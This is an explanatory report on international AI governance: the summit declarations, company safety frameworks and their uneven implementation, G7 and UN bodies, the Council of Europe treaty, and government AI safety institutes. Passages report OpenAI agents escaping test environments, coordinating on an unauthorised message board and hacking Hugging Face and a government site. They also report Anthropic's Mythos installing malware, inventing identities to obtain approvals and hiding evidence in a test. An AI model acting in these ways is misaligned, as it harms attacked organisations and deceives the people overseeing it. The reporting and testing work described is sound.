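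The United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration, as did Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine, which suggests that the text demanded little. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reproduces the wording of its seven "pillars", which cover topics including affordable access, scientific research, job training and energy use. In several pillars, the governments only "take note" of a voluntary scheme, such as a charter for spreading access to AI or a shared library of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the pillars. The closest passage is about security, and in it the governments endorse voluntary measures led by industry.

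Companies also made promises in New Delhi, but on different subjects from those in Seoul. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers agreed to share data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

The United States signed the declaration without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration did not conflict with that position because it was made up of voluntary schemes.

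Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva, in 2027.

### Why did the subject change?

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
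| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 nations | Signed | Did not sign | Shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement (2025) | 61 countries | Refused | Signed | Open, ethical and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 89 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed | Access and development |

Supporters of the wider agenda can point to the number of countries that now take part. Countries such as Bangladesh and Costa Rica have no frontier developers to regulate, but their schools and hospitals could use AI, and they have reason to fear that their people will pay foreign companies for systems that barely work in their languages. A summit devoted to biological weapons and loss of control gives them little reason to send a minister. Even among richer countries, ECFR found before the New Delhi meeting that most middle powers put innovation ahead of governance, citing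 Japan's AI law and India's light-touch approach.

Another, longer-term argument is that if governments ever agree on binding rules for frontier models, they will need the cooperation of countries that host data centres, supply minerals or provide customers. Those countries are more likely to help if earlier talks gave them something they wanted.

One argument against broadening the summits is that governments that signed in New Delhi took on no duty to test a model, report an incident or consult anyone. Another is that work on extreme risks depends most on the few states where developers build the strongest models, so adding dozens of signatories does not advance it much. A third is that leaders' time is limited. Few meetings bring leaders, ministers and the heads of AI companies together, whereas other bodies, including the UN and the development banks, can run programmes on skills and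 access.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit. The incident resembled what the Bletchley signatories had worried about in 2023, and the New Delhi text contained no procedure for governments to handle it.

The agenda could have widened without dropping safety. The Bletchley Declaration covered both development and catastrophic harm, and the seven-pillar text could have included a pillar on safety. American politics probably explains the loss of safety better than the wider agenda does. The Trump administration would not sign even the mild Paris statement, so India may have had to choose between a weak text with the United States and a stronger one without it. An agreement on frontier models would also have had limited value without the country that produces most of them. But the text India got the United States to sign placed no new limits on developers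 in either country.

### What did companies promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments had 16 original signatories, and the UK Government highlighted the range of countries they came from. Besides the large American developers, they included Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK Government last updated the list, published in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

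Each company promised that by that summit it would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the commitments.

The company first assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

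The company then explains which safeguards would keep the risk below the threshold and what it will do if they fall short. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also publish how it is carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

The text leaves companies a good deal of freedom. Each company writes its own thresholds, and its home government gives input only "as appropriate". Companies must explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders in checking their work, so a company could comply by saying that it doesn't. A company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

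### Did the companies keep their promises?

Eleven of the 20 companies had published a framework around the time of the deadline, including a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other nine, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a document covering AI that runs on devices such as phones, and seven had published nothing of the kind. Ten of the original 16 signatories had met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts.

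The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checked the original signatories against each component of the promise and graded them. In a press release, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had missed at least one component, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published a document. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies and probably grades harshly, but its complaint about vague thresholds also appears in later, more detailed work.

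NVIDIA published its framework after the deadline and xAI completed its own, which brought the total to twelve. The list has hardly changed since. A later version of METR's list still includes no framework from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, or the only three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed. The Seoul process has therefore produced no public framework from a Chinese company. This does not prove that Chinese companies do no safety work, since they have made similar promises at home.

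The twelve documents vary widely. According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only Cohere's has neither kind of halting condition, even though a willingness to stop was central to the Seoul promise.

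*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most thorough assessment. It scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

The 18% score does not measure whether companies kept their Seoul commitments. The test's criteria draw on methods that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, and the researchers call these criteria aspirational. Current practice at AI companies is a more useful comparison. A developer that adopted the best provision on each point from its competitors would score 54%, so most companies could improve greatly without inventing anything new.

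Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul text. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and attached no measurable condition. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The signatories also promised to give public reasons for any changes, but the researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

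The frameworks were better on how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model, and ten of the twelve were reasonably clear about this. Seven companies said little or nothing about how often they would test their models, but Naver said it would test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

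The scores have two limitations. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers also scored only what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a thin document could score lower than a careless one that wrote more.

A company's practice can depart far from its framework, as xAI's did. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's threshold for hacking ability, without publishing the customary report of the model's test results. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

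Anthropic, which scored highest in both assessments, changed its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company made the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but a promise to stop that depends on competitors' progress is weaker than the one companies made in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues assessed the earlier version, so their scores do not reflect the change.

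The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) also describes implementation as mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a separate set of American pledges from 2023 and 2024. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged about 41%. The association's technical guidance on meeting such commitments may help its members, but they also have the most staff and receive the most public attention.

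### The G7's Hiroshima Process

At their Hiroshima meeting in May 2023, before the first AI summit, G7 leaders started a process to agree on common rules for advanced AI. Japan, which held the G7 presidency, wanted an approach acceptable to both the EU, which was writing a law, and the United States, which preferred voluntary measures. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

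The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process has eleven points. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after they release a system, report publicly on what it can and cannot do, protect it from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. They should also share information about incidents and support work on technical standards. More than 50 countries, most of them outside the G7, have since joined a "friends group" that supports the process.

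A company can endorse a code of this kind and do nothing, so the G7 asked the OECD to design a way for developers to report on what they were doing. The OECD tested a questionnaire in 2024 and launched the reporting framework in February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

A developer answers questions in seven areas:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
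- what it tells the public about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it labels or traces AI-generated content
- what safety research it pays for
- how its work serves wider social goals

For instance, a company might explain whether it hires outsiders to attack its models before release and what it does with the results. The OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can compare them.

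Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in spring 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a large group of Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, probably partly because Japan's government helped start the process. Meta and xAI did not report, nor did any Chinese developer.

Nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD does not inspect a company's systems, interview its staff or grade its answers, and a company that answers vaguely faces no penalty. Most questions are about a company's general practices, so readers may learn little from a report about the risks of a particular model.

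The reports still have some use. A company that makes a false public statement could be embarrassed later or draw the attention of a consumer-protection agency, and a journalist or investor can ask why one developer describes outside testing and its rival does not. The reports also give smaller companies examples to copy. But a government that needs to know whether a new model can hack into a bank still needs an independent evaluation, because developers fill in the questionnaire themselves.

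### Evian, June 2026

G7 leaders were less interested in questionnaires by the time they met in Evian, France, in June 2026. The US government had just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, and the leaders held a working lunch on AI with more than a dozen company heads. Attendees included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Alexandr Wang of Meta, and the heads of smaller developers from France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, KSAT reported. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended parts of the summit as guests.

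Altman asked the leaders for an "international forum" that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and give governments a place to cooperate. He said companies should not be left to handle safety alone.

Much of what Altman proposed already existed in some form. The evaluation network works on testing methods, and the International AI Safety Report provides analysis. Both grew out of the early summits. Neither gives anyone the power to make a developer submit a model for testing, and Altman did not propose giving the new forum that power.

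As a smaller first step, Macron called for the security and cybersecurity agencies of democratic countries to work together directly, without going through companies. He also said that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. That aim would be hard to combine with Altman's globally accepted standards, which would need China's agreement.

The lunch produced several proposals but no settled plan. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said, "I think the consensus was we need something". Cohere scored lowest in the SaferAI assessment, which suggests that a company can agree that something is needed and still be far from doing it.

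### Which outputs lasted?

The most durable product of the summits is probably Britain's AI safety institute. It had staff and a budget from the start, and its work did not depend on the next host's agenda. It survived changes of government and name, and in 2026 it was still testing new American models before their release. The science report also continued after Bletchley, with a named chair and a regular publication date.

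Safety frameworks lasted because legislators made use of them. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies. Six months later there were eleven, and the Seoul deadline is the most likely explanation for much of that growth. California has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a framework. Mistral, which never published one under the Seoul commitments, signed the code and will need to supply one for any model that poses systemic risk.

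The Hiroshima code continues as a reporting exercise, mainly because the OECD has staff to run it. Its future depends on whether developers still see some benefit in reporting.

In Seoul, 27 nations promised to set shared thresholds for AI risk, but the promise did not last. The governments gave no institution the task of drafting the thresholds, and the host of the next summit did not want to discuss them. As a result, the companies still decide for themselves what level of risk is intolerable, and they can change their decisions, as Anthropic's 2026 policy change showed.

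It is too early to judge the New Delhi schemes. The charter and the Trusted AI Commons have many endorsers, but so did the Paris statement. If the Commons has a funded team and regular users by the time governments meet in Geneva, it will have achieved more than most of what leaders have signed at these summits.

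## What can the United Nations and treaties do?

The host of each AI summit picks the guests and can drop subjects the previous host cared about. The United Nations offers more continuity because it has permanent staff, and each of its 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind governments or companies. The Security Council can issue binding orders, though it has so far only held debates on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from both the UN and the EU, drew up the first binding treaty devoted to AI.

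### How the UN got its AI bodies

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, which encouraged governments to make AI safe and consistent with human rights, and to help poorer countries use it. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, which focused on skills and infrastructure in developing countries. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, probably an allusion to American limits on chip exports. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. Agreement was easy because neither resolution created a duty or a new institution.

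The idea for new institutions came largely from a group of advisers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, appointed the 39 executives, officials and academics for one year in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. In their final report, in September 2024, the advisers counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. They recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

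Settling the details took another eleven months. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, which built on consultations in January and February 2025, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August, Spain's Foreign Ministry reports in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

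Negotiators broadened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. A June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact. The 24 June draft applied the limit to the resolution itself. By 17 July, the draft had extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do, and the final text kept this wording. The boundary is awkward in practice because a general-purpose model that writes office software may also help an army choose targets. Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings.

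Under the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), neither body can set rules, inspect developers or demand information from them. The Assembly gave them no new money, so UN staff must support them from existing resources. It invited voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and companies, and donors must make their contributions public.

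### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates answered an open call, Secretary-General Guterres recommended a list, and the UN General Assembly appointed the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so American and Chinese researchers cannot dominate the Panel. Candidates must disclose financial and personal conflicts of interest, and UN employees cannot serve.

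The consensus of August 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans joined it anyway, since members do not represent their governments.

One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

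The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, so it can say how strong the evidence for a danger is but cannot tell governments which laws to pass. It synthesises existing research, so it does not test models itself.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Panel found that AI is advancing far faster than governments' ability to regulate it, and that countries without scientific evidence to guide them will fall further behind, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The Panel also warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations.

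The report also covers who gains from AI. According to UN News' account of the launch, *‘The science is here’* (2026), the benefits go mainly to places that already have strong institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, AI can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that weren't designed for them.

None of this would surprise a specialist, and the International AI Safety Report had already covered much of the material on risk. The co-chairs more modestly called their work a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that do not develop AI, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. A ministry in a small country may have no one who can judge a developer's claims about its own model, but it can now cite a source that its government helped to create.

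In September the Panel issued a more pointed thematic brief on AI agents and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel described how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The attack happened in July, so the UN gave governments an expert account of it within about two months. But the Panel has no right to question a company's staff or examine its records, so its account depended on what OpenAI and outside investigators had published.

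### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments held the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. It took place alongside two larger technology gatherings, including the AI for Good summit run by the UN agency ITU. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said the week before that he would attend.

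The programme had to include a high-level session for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report and discussions open to companies, researchers and campaigners. The Assembly's list of seven subjects is long for a meeting of at most two days. Safe and trustworthy systems are one subject, and the others include skills and computing capacity in poorer countries, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of national rules.

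The formal product of the Dialogue is a summary written by the co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate it line by line, so no country can block it or has to stand by it. Such a summary can show where opinions converge, but it is less useful for holding governments to their word later.

The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Guterres, who has pushed for both, will hand over to a new secretary-general in January 2027, before that review.

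### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council discussed AI every year from 2023 to 2025. Its 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France called the meeting while it held the Council's rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace because AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry more widely available. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

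Four outside speakers briefed the Council. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He asked governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. Under a licensing system, a developer needs official permission before it can go ahead.

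Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to check one another's compliance. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

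The United States accepted little of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In the speech quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he pointed to American work with developers on testing and fixing security flaws, and told other countries to legislate for their own people. The weakness in this position is that Australians, for instance, cannot elect the legislators who oversee OpenAI.

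China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for using a technological monopoly to seek "digital hegemony", and said AI should not become a game for rich countries. Many developing countries share that complaint. Fu did not commit China to letting anyone inspect a Chinese developer.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be among governments and work by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, instead called for work towards a single set of global principles, along with rigorous testing and more access to what developers are doing, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's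 *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said that governments could not "outsource to private companies" the duty to protect their people.

Elected members, which sit on the Council for two years and have no veto, include some of the strongest supporters of international rules. Greece's foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, told a side event in New York that the world needed a powerful international regulator, with licences, supervision and penalties, according to Dnews' *Γεραπετρίτης από ΟΗΕ*. But the ambassador of Latvia, which held the presidency in November, said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this task belonged to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia and Greece also set up an informal expert group on emerging threats,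 whose first session was planned for November.

On 24 November Latvia held a debate on technology and conflict, where Latvian President Edgars Rinkēvičs called for testing models before release, evaluating them independently and sharing information about incidents (Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026)). At the same debate, Guterres asked for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the manufacturers responsible.

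The Council could do more than debate if its permanent members agreed. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to make AI developers guard against helping such groups. Of the speakers' proposals in September, Amodei's ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is closest to this precedent, and no permanent member has an obvious interest in opposing it. The United States would almost certainly veto a licensing requirement, however.

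### The Council of Europe's treaty

The 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and eleven other states, including Canada, Japan and the United States. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. Any country may apply to join once it takes effect.

A state that ratifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, for example, the state must ensure that officials assess the risks beforehand and keep adequate records, and that a person who loses the benefit can learn enough about the decision to challenge it. The state must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or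 a ban.

Each state must address the risks that other companies create, but it may either apply the convention's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". American negotiators had pressed for this flexibility, while the EU wanted the convention to cover companies in full.

The treaty does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could use that exception to argue that the treaty covers an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's files. But the treaty does not require developers to have frontier models tested before release, and it sets no capability thresholds.

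Signatories include Britain, Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. China has not signed. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and ratification under Donald Trump looks very unlikely given what Kratsios told the Security Council.

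Even once in force, the treaty would rely mostly on states reporting on themselves to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines. The EU's AI Act already sets stricter rules. The treaty could matter more in countries that have no AI law, because ratifying it would oblige them to write one or adapt existing laws.

### What the atomic energy agency and the climate panel can do

People who want a stronger international body for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has checked civilian nuclear programmes since the late 1950s. Its most important power is inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure stocks, put seals and cameras on equipment, and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. If the agency's board finds that a state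 has broken its obligations, the board can report that state to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran later that year.

The UN's AI bodies have nothing comparable. No treaty obliges a state to declare its frontier models, and the Panel has no inspectors.

Copying the agency would also be difficult, because AI is harder to track than nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either requires large plants and leaves physical traces. A thief could carry a finished AI model away on a few storage drives. Inspectors could more easily count advanced chips and large data centres, but visiting a data centre does not by itself reveal what the chips are computing.

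The IAEA's history also gives reason to doubt that a strong agency could control the strongest states. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they have offered. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. A similar agency for AI might inspect Brazil and South Korea thoroughly but have little access to American and Chinese developers.

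The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a closer match for the Scientific Panel, since it also reviews existing research and does not carry out inspections. It involves far more people, and the first part of its latest full assessment, published in 2021, had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 papers. The larger difference is that delegates from the IPCC's member states go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists and approve every sentence. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments cannot easily dispute the science afterwards. The first IPCC report, in 1990, gave negotiators a shared starting point for the UN climate convention they adopted two years later.

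Governments do not approve the AI Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's, so the Panel can work quickly. It could not have produced its brief on the Hugging Face attack under IPCC procedures, where full assessments come every five to seven years. The drawback is that the United States, which voted against the Panel's membership, has never endorsed any of the Panel's findings.

Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, an advantage that no change of procedure would give the AI Panel. Much of the evidence about frontier models is inside the companies that build them, and the Panel sees only what those companies publish or what outside testers are free to report.

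### Everyone has a seat, but is the UN too slow?

Guterres argues for the UN's role on the grounds that every country should have a say. In remarks published by the United Nations (2026) for the launch of the Panel's report, he warned that governments and citizens lose influence over the direction of AI while it develops without common rules. He presented the Geneva Dialogue as a place to start acting together, "with every nation at the same table". The 118 countries that his advisers found outside every major AI initiative had no other such forum. Interest among governments has grown quickly. In September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier.

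A stolen or escaped model can operate from any country with computers to run it, so rules that cover only the G7 leave gaps elsewhere. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) called the 2025 UN resolution a timely and substantive step when consensus was hard to find.

Critics reply that the UN cannot keep up with AI. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* argues that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, and that AI evolves faster than diplomats can reach agreement. The UN's record supports the critics. The Panel's first report appeared 21 months after governments agreed to create it in September 2024. The earliest negotiated text on priorities, which will not be binding, is due in 2027.

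Slow procedures are only part of the UN's difficulty with AI. The Security Council acted quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because its permanent members wanted to. Within 17 days it passed Resolution 1373, which ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. On AI, the United States rejects global rules in principle, and faster meetings would not change its position. Any new body would face the same refusal, including the institution that Finland and Norway propose in their September Call.

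The more serious objection is that major powers can ignore the UN, but this matters less for work that needs no power over developers. If governments in Africa, Asia and Europe adopted one definition of an AI incident, as Bengio asked, they could compare reports and notice sooner that the same model was causing trouble in several places. They could begin in the consultations before the May 2027 Dialogue. The United States could refuse to take part, but it has no veto in the General Assembly, where the other members can vote as they did on the Panel.

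## Which countries test advanced models, and how do they share what they find?

Unlike the UN's Scientific Panel, some governments test models themselves through AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that examine advanced models and study their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023. Nine countries and the EU now belong to a network of such bodies, but the bodies differ greatly in their access to models and in what they can require of developers.

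### How does an institute test a model?

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has voluntary agreements under which major developers let it examine models before release, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers send tasks to the model.

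Testers often want a version of a model with fewer restrictions than the public one. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn something about its safeguards but little about its ability, and a determined criminal may find a way around the refusal. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that British researchers remove many of a model's restrictions before giving it difficult problems.

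The institute then chooses what to measure. It can test whether a model can do something dangerous, how easily a user can bypass its safeguards, or what it does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In one recent test, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do any of this, and the researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

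Staff run each task several times because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also adjust the instructions, tools and computing power to find out how well the model can perform, a process called elicitation. Afterwards they read the records of the runs to check that a broken test did not cause the failures.

The developer sees the findings and can strengthen the model's safeguards before release, but the public sees less. Canada's institute favours openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous biological, chemical or hacking material and the details of successful jailbreaks, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Publishing the test questions would make them less useful, since developers might train later models on the answers. An institute may also have to protect a company's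 commercial secrets. The British institute does not approve or ban models, so a published result is not a safety certificate.

### A simulated attack on a company's network

One British evaluation from spring 2026 used a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Each model started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete a 32-step attack by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

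A test with a long chain of steps can reveal differences between models that tests of single skills can miss. Suppose that all 32 steps of the attack are equally hard and that one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps will complete the attack only about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32), while one that succeeds at about 98.4% of steps will complete it 60% of the time. The two models would look almost equally good in a test of one step.

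The test shows that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 can carry out a complete attack under these conditions, but ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview is better. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The institute cautioned that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against a company's defended systems.

A government relying only on the developers would have had each company's account of its own model, but no common test for comparing them. It would also have known less about how fast models were improving. In November 2025 the British institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two new models then exceeded that trend too. Other governments could read these results for free, but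 only once Britain chose to publish them, and they could not request tests on their own systems or in their own languages.

### Which institutes have power, money and access?

| Body | Legal power over developers | Budget or staff | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | None | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Wide, but voluntary |
| EU: AI Office | Can demand access, order changes and impose fines | About 125 staff, 36 of them in the evaluation unit | Its clearest powers begin when a model reaches the market |
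| Japan: AI Safety Institute | None | A few dozen staff | Little public information |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | None | Part of a university centre set up with S$50 million in 2022 | Little public information |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | None of its own; a ministry enforces the AI law | About 30 staff planned at launch | Little public information |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | None | C$50 million over five years | Little public information |
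| France: INESIA | None | Draws on four existing public bodies | Little public information |

Britain has the most experienced testers outside the United States but cannot force developers to cooperate. The EU has that legal power but fewer people to use it. The other five work mainly on testing methods, standards and research, and none has advertised access to unreleased models as broad as Britain's.

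Britain's access to new models depends on others, as it found in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access, but his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

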